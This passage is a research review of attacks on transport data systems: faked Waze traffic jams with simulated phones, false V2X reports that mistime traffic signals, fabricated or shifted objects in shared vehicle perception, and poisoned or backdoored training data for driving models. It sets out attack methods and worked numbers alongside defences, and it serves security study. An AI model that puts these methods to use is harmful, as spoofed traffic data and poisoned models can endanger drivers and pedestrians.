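The estimate falls abruptly when the share of false cars passes one half. With 100 real cars and 99 false ones, the rule gives 35.1 mph, and two more false cars lower this to 14.9 mph. The attacker would need 167 false cars to bring the plain mean below the 20 mph threshold. An attacker could also hide a real jam. If two real cars are crawling at 5 mph and three false ones report 45 mph, the estimate is 38.6 mph. A median also fails at one half, because it takes the value of whichever group is larger.

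These examples go somewhat beyond the evidence. Waze displayed speeds only for traffic jams, so the team could not see what it calculated for free-flowing traffic. On local roads, they fitted the rule with slow cars at 5 mph and fast cars at 15 mph, then checked it with fast cars at 30 mph and a slow majority. They did not test it at 45 mph, and the result for an honest majority at that speed is the least certain. Waze may have changed its method since.

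A false jam could increase the attacker's majority by diverting honest drivers. If half of them take another route, fewer honest reports come from that road, and the attacker needs fewer false cars to keep the jam on the map. The 50-minute test did not measure this effect because its "honest" cars kept coming whatever the map showed.

### Sybil attacks

A rule that favours the majority assumes that each report comes from a separate driver, so its resistance to a Sybil attack depends on how easily one party can invent drivers. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, 2014) described an earlier attack on Waze that faked traffic jams and changed the routes offered to drivers. According to Gang Wang and colleagues, that attack used no more than 15 simulated phones. Wang's team could run only ten complete simulated phones at a time on their own laptop. They then wrote small programs that imitated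 only the app's messages, and one ordinary server could run 1,000 of these using 2% of its processor.

The researchers simulated 1,000 Waze cars driving down a secluded Texas highway at 15 mph in the middle of the night. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept showing it for the whole hour of the test, even though every fake car used the same IP address. No other Waze users were within miles, so one fake car would have been enough to create the jam. The test showed that Waze accepted 1,000 fake cars at once, but it did not test them against real rush-hour traffic.

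Services can make fake drivers harder to create. Ben Sinai proposed using information from the mobile network and looking for unusual behaviour. Gang Wang's team considered having Waze check that a phone's internet address belongs to a mobile carrier, but an attacker could pass this check by buying a mobile data plan. Waze already verified new accounts by text message, but attackers could get round this with disposable phone numbers. The team proposed recording when phones come physically close to one another, which simulated phones cannot easily do.

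Discarding every report that conflicts with others would be worse than doing nothing. A conflict does not show which reports are false, and an attacker could remove genuine reports by contradicting them.

Real phones can also mislead a navigation service. Malwarebytes' *Google Maps* (2020) describes a performance in which the Berlin artist Simon Weckert walked with 99 phones in a cart and made Google Maps show a heavy traffic jam. The phones really were moving slowly along the street, so checking their identity or location would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was to treat each phone as a car. A bus full of passengers could unintentionally cause a similar error, though a service might recognise phones that always move together.

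Waze responded publicly to the Santa Barbara research in April 2016, mainly because the same simulated cars could follow real users. According to Sophos' *How to prevent snoops from stalking you in Waze with ghost drivers* (2016), the company said it had added safeguards against this and that no similar attacks had happened in real-world conditions without the participants' knowledge. The statement concerned tracking, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone had faked traffic jams, and Waze might not have noticed a successful fake. That month's version of the app sent positions only while the user was driving. Gang Wang's team estimated that this reduced a typical user's location data to about a tenth. The change considerably improved privacy but did not help Waze check whether a reported position was true.

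### False arrivals at traffic signals

A traffic signal can be easier to mislead than a map, because one vehicle may be enough even on a busy road. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) studied I-SIG, a signal controller developed with sponsorship from the US Department of Transportation. Cars with V2X equipment broadcast their position and speed, and a roadside computer estimates when each will reach the stop line, then times the green lights to minimize total delay. Tests at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, had found that I-SIG reduced total delay by 26.6%.

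The attacker in this study controls the equipment in one car and signs its messages with that car's valid certificate. They cannot pose as other cars, but they can report a false position and speed, even while parked at a petrol station beside the junction. I-SIG's default settings give a single late-arriving car far too much influence on the signal plan, even though the system typically plans for more than 100 cars.

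By default, I-SIG plans only two stages ahead, so each direction gets a single green light in the plan. It first finds the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then chooses the one with the least delay. If a false report describes a car that will arrive late, the light stays green until the reported arrival time or until the maximum green time runs out, and traffic in the other directions has to wait.

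Suppose the real cars on the main road need 15 seconds of green, and 20 cars are waiting on the side street. A false report adds a main-road car that will arrive in 40 seconds. Keeping the light green for it delays each side-street car by 25 seconds, or 500 seconds in total. A controller that planned a second green for the main road could make the invented car wait for that one. Even if that car waited a minute, the total delay would be far lower.

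Chen and colleagues tested every possible false arrival in 873 simulated traffic situations and kept the most harmful one for each. With the default settings, the attack raised total delay by 68.1% on average. If a junction had 100 hours of delay without I-SIG, the system would reduce this to 73.4 hours, and the attack would then raise it to about 123. This comparison is rough because it combines road-test and simulation results. When the controller planned five stages ahead, the attack raised total delay by only 11.5%.

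The developers chose two-stage planning because the roadside computer must finish its plan within the minimum green time, usually five to seven seconds, and longer plans risked missing that deadline. Without an attack, two-stage planning caused only 6.5% more delay than five-stage planning, so ordinary testing did little to reveal the problem.

Longer plans help less while many cars lack V2X equipment. Until at least 95% of cars have it, I-SIG estimates the positions of the rest. It treats the queue in a lane as extending to the farthest stopped car that has sent a message, and counts one car for every 6.56 metres. A false report of a car stopped 131 metres from the stop line can therefore fill an empty lane with about 20 nonexistent cars. This attack increased delay by about 34% even with five-stage planning. The attacker does not need a Sybil attack, because I-SIG's estimate adds the other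 cars.

All the attack results come from simulation. For a more realistic test, the team filmed traffic at a real junction for an hour, counted the cars and simulated the same flow. In the simulated attack, cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lanes and blocked the traffic going straight ahead. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute. The attack caused this jam while staying within the minimum and maximum green times that the signal hardware enforces.

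Chen and colleagues recommend faster roadside computers, better algorithms for the years when many cars lack V2X, and detection with sensors that the road authority controls. Shen, Wan and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, pursue the last idea in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, which combines roadside sensors with rules that real traffic should always obey.

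I-SIG follows a fixed algorithm, so the researchers could trace its weakness to one setting, the two-stage limit. More recent research examines controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries different signal timings and receives a numerical reward for good results, such as short queues. The trained network has no comparable setting that an engineer could find by reading the code, so engineers would probably discover a similar weakness only through testing.

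*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) classifies earlier attacks on deep reinforcement learning (DRL) signal controllers by what the attacker must know and control. Some require access to the neural network's internal values, which the attacker uses to calculate the most damaging change to its input. Others tamper with the reward. When this is done during training, it is called poisoning, and the controller may learn to prefer timings that create long queues. Still others require many cooperating vehicles or Sybil identities. The paper argues that a realistic attacker would have one vehicle, see only the traffic on its own approach, and could send only a limited number of false messages. To its authors' knowledge, nobody had studied this case for traffic signals.

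The attacker in the I-SIG study also has only one car, but receives all the V2X messages around the junction and knows which algorithm the controller uses. An attack that requires more knowledge is less likely to succeed outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues define risk as impact multiplied by likelihood in their survey of attacks on transport data, so the 68.1% figure alone doesn't show how serious the risk is.

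### Poisoning of traffic estimation and prediction

Traffic agencies use models to estimate quantities they do not measure directly, such as queue length, and to predict traffic. False reports can affect these models long after the false jam has disappeared from the map. Suppose a model predicts Monday's speed on a road by averaging the last ten Mondays. If traffic normally moves at 45 mph, one false jam at 10 mph lowers the prediction to 41.5 mph. If all ten Mondays had a false jam, the prediction would be 10 mph. Diverted drivers may also cause a real jam on the detour, and the historical data will then include accurate records of traffic that the attack caused.

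Wang (2023), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods*, a University of Washington dissertation, develops a general model of such attacks. Its author, Feilong Wang, also led the survey. An attack of this kind is an optimisation problem with two levels:

choose the change δ that maximises the error of w\*

w\* = the model parameters that best fit the altered data, x + δ

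The operator solves the lower problem by fitting the model as usual, unaware that the data has changed. The attacker solves the upper problem by predicting how the fitted model will respond to each possible change. The changes also have to look plausible. In the queue example, Wang includes a constraint based on how cars follow one another, since a car cannot drive through the one in front.

How much damage the attacker can do depends on the model's sensitivity. Wang analyses this with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far the output can move when the input changes:

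change in output ≤ L × change in input

A small falsification can cause only a small error in the estimate if the model's L is small, but it may ruin the estimate if L is large.

One of the dissertation's test cases estimates queue length by fitting a straight line to the delays of cars that pass a signal in one cycle. In a simplified version, five cars arrive 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds after the light turns red, and their delays are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 seconds. The fitted line reaches zero at 40 seconds, when the queue has cleared. If an attacker adds 10 seconds to the delay of the middle car, the line reaches zero at 42 seconds. If the attacker adds the 10 seconds to the last car's delay instead, the line reaches zero at 47.5 seconds, because a point at the end of a line has more effect on its slope.

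The spacing of the arrival times matters even more. Suppose the cars arrive at 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 seconds, with delays of 24, 22, 20, 18 and 16 seconds. The original line is the same as before and still reaches zero at 40 seconds. But if the attacker adds 10 seconds to the last car's delay, the line becomes flat, and the model predicts that the queue will never clear. The slope is five times as sensitive to the last car as it was when the arrivals were spread out. Operators can therefore make the estimate more robust by collecting reports over a longer part of the cycle, whether or not they also check that the reports are true.

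Wang's other test case is a support vector machine, which classifies vehicles by drawing a boundary between the classes. The boundary depends only on the examples that lie close to it or on the wrong side. A small change to an example deep inside its own class has no effect, so an attacker would concentrate on the borderline vehicles, which are also the ones an honest supplier is most likely to mislabel.

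Wang's defence relies on a trusted reference, a smaller set of data that the operator has reason to believe and uses to judge the rest. This reference comes from roadside infrastructure that collects and transmits data securely. Wang detects suspicious data with an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random points until each value stands alone. Unusual values tend to need fewer splits. Suppose phones and a road detector disagree about the queue by 0, 1, 1, 2 and 12 cars in five cycles. A random cut between 0 and 12 has a five in six chance of falling between 2 and 12, where it would isolate the suspicious cycle immediately.

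Feilong Wang reports that this fairly simple method was effective against attacks on queue estimates and against several kinds of false satellite positioning, including ones designed to be hard to notice. The tests used traffic simulations, one based on the streets of downtown Seattle. The comparison can only be as precise as the normal agreement between phones and detectors. If the two often differ by two cars, an attacker can probably add two cars to the estimate without being noticed. Coverage also limits the method, because agencies buy phone data largely for roads where they have no detectors.

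## False objects in perception shared between vehicles

A road agency can take minutes to compare phone data with its detectors, but a car that uses cooperative perception combines other vehicles' sensor data with its own ten or more times a second and may brake based on the result.

### How vehicles combine what they sense

Most research systems use lidar, and each cycle has five steps. Each vehicle first scans its surroundings, producing a cloud of points where laser pulses hit something. A neural network then encodes the points as a feature map, a grid laid over the road as seen from above, where each cell holds a list of numbers describing what the sensor found there. The vehicle sends its data, position and heading by radio. The receiving vehicle shifts and rotates the data to match its own position. Finally, it combines the data from all the vehicles, and a detection network draws a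 box around each object.

Alignment can fail without an attacker. A one-degree error in the sender's heading misplaces an object 40 metres from the sender by 0.7 metres. A delay of a tenth of a second misplaces a car travelling at 15 m/s by 1.5 metres unless the software corrects for it. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that vehicles covered more area and detected more of the objects present when they cooperated, but that uncertainty about the vehicles' locations dominated once it passed a moderate threshold.

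The benefits are large when positions are accurate. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) divided a roundabout scene into cells and measured what share of the occupied cells a car recognised as occupied. The car recognised 82% alone and 94% with six participants, while the area in view grew by 260%. Cars without V2X equipment also appear in the shared picture, because equipped vehicles report everything they detect. *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026) points out that this makes the method useful even while few cars have the equipment. Reporting everything also lets one dishonest sender make false claims about any object nearby, whereas the attacker at the traffic signal could only misreport his own car.

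### What a false sender can change

The receiving vehicle's result depends on its own data, the attacker's data and the data from everyone else:

y = g(f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(X_N))

V is the receiving vehicle's sensor data, A is the attacker's, and X₁ to X_N come from the honest vehicles. The function f is the processing before the data is sent, g is the processing afterwards, and y is the resulting list of objects. The attacker adds a change δ to its own contribution:

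y′ = g(f(V), f(A) + δ, f(X₁), …, f(X_N))

The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes one object appear, disappear or move. This is decision-time manipulation, because the model g stays the same. Signatures do not prevent it, since a dishonest participant with valid credentials can sign false data. Timing limits the attacker, who has to send δ before the other vehicles' data for the same moment arrives and so must work from the previous frame.

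The form in which vehicles share sensor data determines how much they must send. One lidar frame takes about 4 megabytes, according to *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025). At ten frames a second, each car would have to transmit 320 megabits per second over a radio channel perhaps 20 MHz wide, which is impractical. Sharing features extracted from the frames reduces the volume, and sharing lists of detected objects reduces it much further.

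The choice also affects what an attacker can do by sending false data. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (USENIX Security 2024), Zhang, Jin and colleagues measured in simulation how often an attacker could insert or remove an object.

| What vehicles share | Data volume | What a false sender can change | Insertion succeeded | Removal succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points (early fusion) | Very large | Its own points, within what a real lidar could record | 86.0% | 87.3% |
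| Learned features (intermediate fusion) | Moderate | The numbers in its own feature map, which have fewer physical limits | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists (late fusion) | Small | The entries in its own list | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The results for object lists arise because the receiving vehicle keeps any object that appears on at least one list. An attacker can therefore insert a car with one false report, but cannot remove a real car that an honest vehicle reports. Requiring two reports would make insertion harder, but the receiving vehicle would then ignore a real pedestrian whom only one car could detect. An attacker can also report a false position for a real car and claim high confidence in it. When several lists contain the same car, the software keeps the entry with the highest confidence, even if its position is false.

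Researchers nevertheless favour sharing features, because object lists discard weak evidence. Two cars might each have too few lidar points on a half-hidden cyclist to list an object there, but their combined features might be enough to detect the cyclist.

### Inserting and removing objects

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested each attack in 300 simulated scenarios of ten frames each, with three to five cooperating cars. One car was the attacker, and the object it tried to insert or remove was less than 30 metres from the receiving vehicle. Each of their attacks on shared points and features succeeded in at least 86% of scenarios.

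The definition of success was fairly generous. An insertion counted if any detected box overlapped the intended place at all, and a removal counted if none did. For insertions, the overlap between the detected box and the intended one averaged about half of the area the two covered together. The false objects were somewhat misplaced, but a car may well brake for an obstacle a metre from where the attacker wanted it.

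The attacks worked better when the attacker was close to the target and honest cars were far away. Pedestrians were easier to remove than vehicles because fewer laser pulses hit them. Randomly dropping 10% of the messages lowered the success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. Objects were difficult to remove against one network that combined proposed objects in a second stage, similar to how a system that shares object lists would.

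The team also repeated an older attack by Tu and colleagues, which aims only to cause as many errors as possible. It added an average of 56 false objects per frame, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way, which a driver or a simple check would notice at once. The older attack produced the desired error at a chosen place in only 14 to 22% of cases, so the newer attack's main advance was control over where the error appears.

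For more realistic data, the researchers drove three Lincoln cars with lidar and V2X radios at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, and recorded eight staged scenes. They then replayed the recordings with false data added and passed the results to Apollo, Baidu's automated driving software. In one scene, a car was turning right on a green light. The attack on shared points made a nonexistent vehicle appear to cross its path in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped. In another, a car was pulling out of a parking place while a real vehicle approached from behind. The attack hid that vehicle for the first 45 frames and failed only in the last five, which was too late, and Apollo reported a collision. The braking and the collision happened only in software.

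### SOMBRA and the weighting of sources

Many systems that share features use attention, a method that calculates how much each vehicle should contribute to each cell of the grid. The combined features of a cell are a weighted sum:

combined features = w₁ × features₁ + w₂ × features₂ + … + w_N × features_N

The weights add up to 1. They let a car with a clear view of a cell count for more than a car whose view is blocked. But the network calculates the weights from the features, so a sender can influence its own weight.

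Chenyi Wang and colleagues exploit this in SOMBRA, the attack described in *From Threat to Trust*. Its false features hide objects and also attract a high weight. As the attacker's weight rises, everyone else's must fall, including that of the receiving vehicle's own sensors. The study derives an upper limit on the attacker's weight:

attacker's weight ≤ e^Δ ÷ (e^Δ + N − 1)

N is the number of vehicles, and Δ is how much the attacker raises the score the network uses to calculate the attacker's weight. Suppose all the vehicles would otherwise have equal scores. With five vehicles and no manipulation, the attacker's weight is 20%. If Δ is 3, the weight rises to 83%. With 50 vehicles, the same Δ gives 29%, but a Δ of 5 gives 75%. Adding honest cars therefore protects the receiving vehicle less than it protected drivers on the Waze map, where false reports had to outnumber honest ones on a busy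 road.

In tests on simulated data with four perception models, the SOMBRA attack hid a target in the receiving vehicle's own line of sight in 97 to 99% of frames on three models and in 78% on the fourth, Where2comm. The receiving vehicle would probably have detected many of these objects by itself, so cooperation left it worse off than driving alone. SOMBRA could also hide all objects at once, which it did in more than 99% of frames on the same three models and in 55% on Where2comm.

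The team also repeated the removal attack by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, which succeeded in only 15% of frames on AttFusion, one of the four models. The original study reported 99.3%, but under different conditions. In the repeated test, the attacker received data only from the receiving vehicle and knew nothing about the other honest cars. A removal also counted as a failure if more than two false objects appeared elsewhere in the frame, and the older attack tended to create many. Comparing the two percentages directly therefore overstates SOMBRA's advantage.

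In a simulated traffic jam with 50 cooperating cars, the SOMBRA attack hid 99% of objects from the AttFusion model. Even without an attack, AttFusion missed 40% of objects because each car's contribution had become so small.

SOMBRA alters the whole feature map, which makes it easier to notice. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) found that LUCIA, a defence from the SOMBRA study that compares feature maps between vehicles, worked particularly well against SOMBRA but poorly against attacks that changed only the area around the target. The same paper reports that SOMBRA removed a single object in 100% of eligible cases, but it measured this by decoding the attacker's own message, which does not show how often the object disappears after the receiving vehicle combines that message with other vehicles' data.

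False data can also delay perception. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) slowed processing on a vehicle testbed by a factor of more than 90, to over three seconds per frame. A car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in three seconds.

### How half a metre becomes a lane change

If an attacker adds a car to the shared data or removes one, the error is large and other vehicles may notice the contradiction. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that instead shifts an existing car by at most half a metre in each frame. It builds on *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang and Mao, 2024), in which a similar attack on simulated data caused hard braking in 26 to 28% of test cases.

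Shifting a car's detected position by half a metre rarely matters by itself, because a car in the middle of its lane still appears to be in that lane. The danger comes from the software that uses the detected positions. A tracker links detections of the same car from frame to frame to estimate its speed and direction. A predictor extends that motion into the future, and the planner brakes if the predicted path comes too close.

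Suppose a car is driving straight in the next lane, but its reported position shifts another 17 centimetres sideways in each of three frames.

| Time | True sideways movement | Reported sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m |
| 0.1 s | 0 m | 0.17 m |
| 0.2 s | 0 m | 0.33 m |
| 0.3 s | 0 m | 0.50 m |

The position is never wrong by more than half a metre, but the car now appears to be moving sideways at about 1.7 m/s (0.5 m ÷ 0.3 s). If the predictor extends this motion for two seconds, it places the car 3.8 metres to the side, more than the width of a typical lane. The receiving vehicle then brakes for a lane change that isn't happening. The attacker can also shift the apparent position of a stopped car that juts into the lane until the way seems clear.

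Real trackers smooth their input, so they would not immediately register the full 1.7 m/s. Like averaging, smoothing removes most random error but only slows the build-up of an error that always points the same way. In the study, the tracker's error built up to about 1.4 metres, and the predicted paths were typically wrong by about 3 to 5 metres.

#### Results on open datasets

Zhang, Zhang and Mao first replayed existing driving data with the attack added, using 102 simulated scenarios from the OPV2V dataset and 45 real-road scenarios from V2X-Real. They counted a case as dangerous if the target's predicted path came within 3 metres of the receiving vehicle, which is close enough to trigger emergency braking in common driving software.

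| | Simulated (OPV2V) | Recorded (V2X-Real) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | 19–50% | 7–11% |
| Attacks caught by earlier defences | 5–13% | 4–7% |

The figure of up to 50% in the paper's abstract applies only to the simulated data. One likely reason for the gap between the simulated and recorded results is that the simulated cars were closer together to begin with. Without the attack, the closest predicted distance averaged about 4.6 metres in the simulated scenarios and about 7 metres in the recorded ones. The attack reduced the average by less than a metre in both, so many more of the simulated cases could fall below the 3-metre threshold.

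The ranges also depend on the attacker's knowledge and the choice of predictor. In simulation, 25 to 46% of cases were dangerous when the attacker knew exactly how the predictor worked, and 19 to 28% were when the attacker could only test its responses. The rates were highest, at 38 to 50%, when the attacker prepared the attack on one predictor and the receiving vehicle used another, Trajectron++, which is more likely to extend small irregularities far into the future. Carmakers could reduce the effect by choosing a less sensitive predictor, although it might react later to a real lane change.

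The earlier defences, CAD, LUCIA and MADE, were each set to raise a false alarm in 5% of honest cases. Some caught no more attacks than flagging 5% of cases at random would. A 4-metre car that moves half a metre sideways covers only 2 square metres of new ground, and honest alignment errors can easily be as large. PoseGuard, a defence proposed in the same paper, caught 58 to 84% of the simulated attacks and about half of the recorded ones.

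#### Closed-loop results

Replayed data cannot show what happens after the receiving vehicle brakes, because every car follows its recorded path. The researchers therefore also ran the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the receiving vehicle's reactions changed what happened next.

In 9 of 12 cases, the shifted car made the receiving vehicle brake on a clear road where it had not braked without the attack. On average, it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. This deceleration of roughly 3.3 m/s² is slightly above the threshold for hard braking in Google's road-safety data. In 4 of the 10 cases where the attack made a stopped car appear to be out of the way, the receiving vehicle braked dangerously late. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

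These experiments show that the error can cause a vehicle to brake, but they are too small to show how often it would. With 9 successes in 12 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 95%. Each simulation had only two cooperating vehicles, the attacker and its target, so no third car shared a correct position. The speeds were also low, and a similar loss of speed on a motorway might cause a rear-end collision or might only inconvenience the driver behind.

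### How well the results transfer to real roads

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the perception model. This is plausible because every participant needs a compatible model and could study the copy in their own car. Manufacturers may also have to share models so that their cars can use each other's features. Attackers do not always need an exact copy. Chenyi Wang and colleagues report over 90% success when they prepared SOMBRA on one model and used it against another. Zhang, Zhang and Mao also moved objects successfully when the receiving vehicle encoded its lidar data with a different network. The attack on shared raw points by Zhang, Jin and colleagues does not require the model's internal values, although parts of it may require running the model to see its output.

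The models are academic and open-source. A manufacturer's system might contain checks that outsiders have never seen or faults that nobody has looked for. The shifting attack also assumes a modular driving system, in which separate programs handle perception, tracking, prediction and planning. Some newer cars use a single network that goes from sensor data almost directly to steering and braking. The study did not test one, so it is unclear whether small errors would build up in the same way.

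The attacker also needs enough computing power to keep up with the lidar. The shifting attack took 36 milliseconds per frame on a server with a powerful graphics processor. SOMBRA took about 51 milliseconds on a computer in a test vehicle, which is more convincing evidence that an attacker could keep up, although the driving data in that test came from a simulator.

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications on cooperative driving and found that researchers still evaluate their systems mainly in simulation, on curated benchmarks and on stored data. The evidence for the benefits of cooperation therefore has much the same weakness as the evidence for its dangers. On real roads, poor radio reception and badly aligned data would probably make precise attacks harder, but they would also make it harder for defenders to distinguish false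 positions from unintentional errors.

### Deployment in 2026

Engineers divide V2X services into stages. In the first, already in series production, vehicles report their own state and hazards. Cooperative perception belongs to the second stage. In September 2026, *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* described this stage as a prominent subject of research and standardisation that had not yet been deployed at large scale. In a third stage, vehicles would coordinate their manoeuvres.

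The two million Volkswagen cars with Car2X belong to the first stage, as does much of Europe's new roadside equipment. According to Volkswagen, Germany's motorway operator has put Car2X in more than 1,000 roadworks trailers, and Austria has roadside units throughout its motorway network. A false hazard warning is possible in these systems today, but the cars do not exchange the feature maps that SOMBRA manipulates.

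Several companies demonstrated or announced more advanced systems in 2026. Aptiv and its subsidiary Wind River presented the one closest to the research in March, as a proof of concept. It sent one vehicle's sensor data over Verizon's 5G network to another vehicle, which treated the data as input from an additional sensor. The companies say the link is fast enough for automatic emergency braking. Kapsch TrafficCom (2026) announced a demonstration in Sacramento in which an automated Valeo test car would use V2X messages to brake for a stand-in pedestrian behind a blind corner. At the same event, roadside sensors reported road users and vehicles without V2X equipment, according to 森脇 (2026), in *アウディやVWが参画、次世代コネクテッドカー技術の実証実験…V2X料金収受に成功*.

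Roadside sensing has probably come furthest. Commsignia (2026), which sells V2X equipment, says it already combines roadside lidar and cameras with radio units to protect pedestrians. Its press release quotes an official from Utah's transport department on using sensors at intersections to warn drivers. A roadside unit that reports pedestrians is sharing something close to an object list, and laboratory work on that kind of sharing found that false objects are easy to insert and real ones hard to remove. An attacker would need control of the agency's equipment or of another sender that the car accepts.

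False warnings and false objects from roadside equipment are therefore already a risk, though for now they mostly reach a human driver. The risk from shared features is still a future one, since none of these deployments or demonstrations is described as exchanging learned features between customers' cars.

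## Poisoned training data and maps from outside suppliers

A false record in an archive can keep affecting a model long after the record's supplier has gone, whereas a false object in shared perception disappears soon after the attacker stops sending it.

### How a false record persists

Suppose a carmaker buys dashcam clips, and the seller has edited a cyclist out of one of them. The carmaker stores the clip, probably with backups and copies for several teams. Months later, an engineer selects it for a training set about junctions. Even a careful annotator labels only what is visible and draws no box where the cyclist was, so the label is false too. The carmaker then trains a model on the whole set and installs the model in its cars.

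A poisoned clip is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it. Before training, the carmaker only has to find and delete every copy. Deleting the clip after training doesn't change the model, and no parameter is shaped by that clip alone, so the carmaker has to retrain without it and update the cars. If the old model has labelled other recordings, those labels may be wrong too.

### What the attacker wants from the trained model

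The two-level problem behind the attack on queue estimates also covers other goals if a general measure of the attacker's success, G, replaces the error:

choose δ, changing at most k of the m records, to maximise G(w\*)

As before, δ is the change to the records, and w\* is the set of parameters the operator gets by training on the altered records. The limit k matters because a supplier usually provides only part of the data, and because large changes are easier to notice.

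For general degradation, G is the model's average error on ordinary inputs. The operator has a good chance of noticing, since any reasonable test will show that the model has become worse. For a targeted error, G depends on a few chosen inputs, such as images of one junction, and the average error barely changes. For a backdoor, G measures both the planted behaviour and normal performance when the trigger is absent. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can test the model extensively without finding the backdoor.

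Finding the best δ is expensive, because the attacker would have to retrain a model to evaluate each possible change. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, use a shortcut. Training proceeds in small steps, each of which moves the parameters in the direction that most reduces the error on the training data. On a substitute model of their own, the attackers calculate the direction that would teach it the malicious behaviour. They then adjust the poisoned records until ordinary training moves the model in nearly the same direction. They measure the remaining difference like this:

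misalignment = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) ÷ (|g₁| × |g₂|)

Here g₁ is the direction of ordinary training on the altered data, and g₂ is the direction the attacker wants. The result is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are at right angles.

### How a few records move a threshold

Suppose an insurer buys braking recordings to train a model that separates emergency stops from routine braking. The model's only parameter is a threshold halfway between the average decelerations of the two groups. Ten routine recordings average 2 m/s² and ten emergency stops average 6 m/s², so the threshold is 4 m/s². The gentlest emergency stop, at 4.1 m/s², is just above it, and the other nine are at 5 m/s² or more. A supplier now adds two recordings.

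| Training data | Routine average | Emergency average | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 original recordings | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| With 2 stops at 8 m/s², falsely labelled routine | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| With 2 stops at 9 m/s², correctly labelled emergency | 2 m/s² | 6.5 m/s² | 4.25 m/s² |

In both cases the additions are 9% of the data, and the model now classifies the stop at 4.1 m/s² as routine. An auditor who watched the video could find the false labels. The stops at 9 m/s² would pass the same audit because they were real emergencies. They bias the model because the supplier picked unusually violent stops. A supplier whose customers all drive sports cars might introduce the same bias without meaning to.

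The supplier could also plant a backdoor. Suppose each recording includes the version number of the app that made it, and the supplier labels several violent stops as routine and marks them as version 7.3. A model flexible enough to use the version number can learn that braking recorded by version 7.3 is always routine. Its threshold for other versions stays at 4 m/s², so tests on those recordings would show no loss of accuracy.

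### Damaged shapes and flipped labels

Researchers often enlarge small datasets by augmentation, which creates new training examples from existing ones. Some have suggested that this also cleans poisoned data, because a generator tends to reproduce the most common features of its examples, and most examples are not poisoned. Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues tested this idea in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, using the kind of three-dimensional point data that lidar produces. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates examples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

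The team trained a classifier to tell two kinds of object apart, using 1,500 shapes of each. To poison the data, they randomly deleted half the points in each of a set of shapes of one kind, but kept the correct label. In one series of tests, the classifier trained directly on the poisoned data. In the other, the GAN trained on that data first, and the classifier learned the poisoned kind of object from the GAN's output. The table shows how many more objects the classifier missed after poisoning, as a share of all 600 test shapes.

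| Poisoning rate | Without augmentation | With GAN augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Only half of the test shapes were of the poisoned kind, so at the highest poisoning rate the classifier missed about 12% more of those objects without augmentation and about 35% more with it. The GAN made the damage worse, probably because it learned to treat thinned-out shapes as normal and produced more of them.

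The shapes came from ModelNet, a library of computer-aided designs, so they lacked the noise and hidden surfaces of real lidar scans. Lazrag and colleagues tried one generator and one kind of damage, and they didn't test a backdoor. Their result shows that augmentation can't be assumed to clean data reliably, though other methods might do better. They also estimate that the effect on a car's decisions rises from 4% to 13%, but the estimate depends partly on link strengths they assigned by judgement. Anyone who can contribute files to a public dataset could carry out this attack. A 40% share is large for one contributor, but faulty equipment could thin out that many scans if most of the dataset came from the same fleet.

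False labels can affect systems that protect vehicles as well as those that drive them. In *LFD-IDS* (2025), Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli studied an intrusion detector that classifies readings of tyre temperature, tyre pressure and position as normal or as a sign of a cyberattack. They tested two versions of an attack that flips 30 to 50% of the training labels. In the more damaging version, the reported accuracy fell from 99.96% to 67.26% with 30% of labels flipped and to 51.09% with 50% flipped.

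These numbers probably exaggerate the damage. The paper gives the same two figures for the last round of training and for the separate test. If the team scored the detector against flipped labels, even a perfect detector would get only 70% when 30% of the labels were wrong, and 50% when half were. The reported values are close to these limits. The result with half the labels flipped is also unsurprising because random flipping at that rate in a two-class problem removes all the information the labels contain.

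The proposed defence sorts the readings into two clusters by similarity and gives readings near the centre of a cluster that cluster's label. It restored the reported accuracy to more than 99.85%. However, the cyberattacks in the data were simulated outliers, such as tyre pressures far outside the usual range, which form a separate cluster. Readings that an attacker changed only slightly would not separate in this way.

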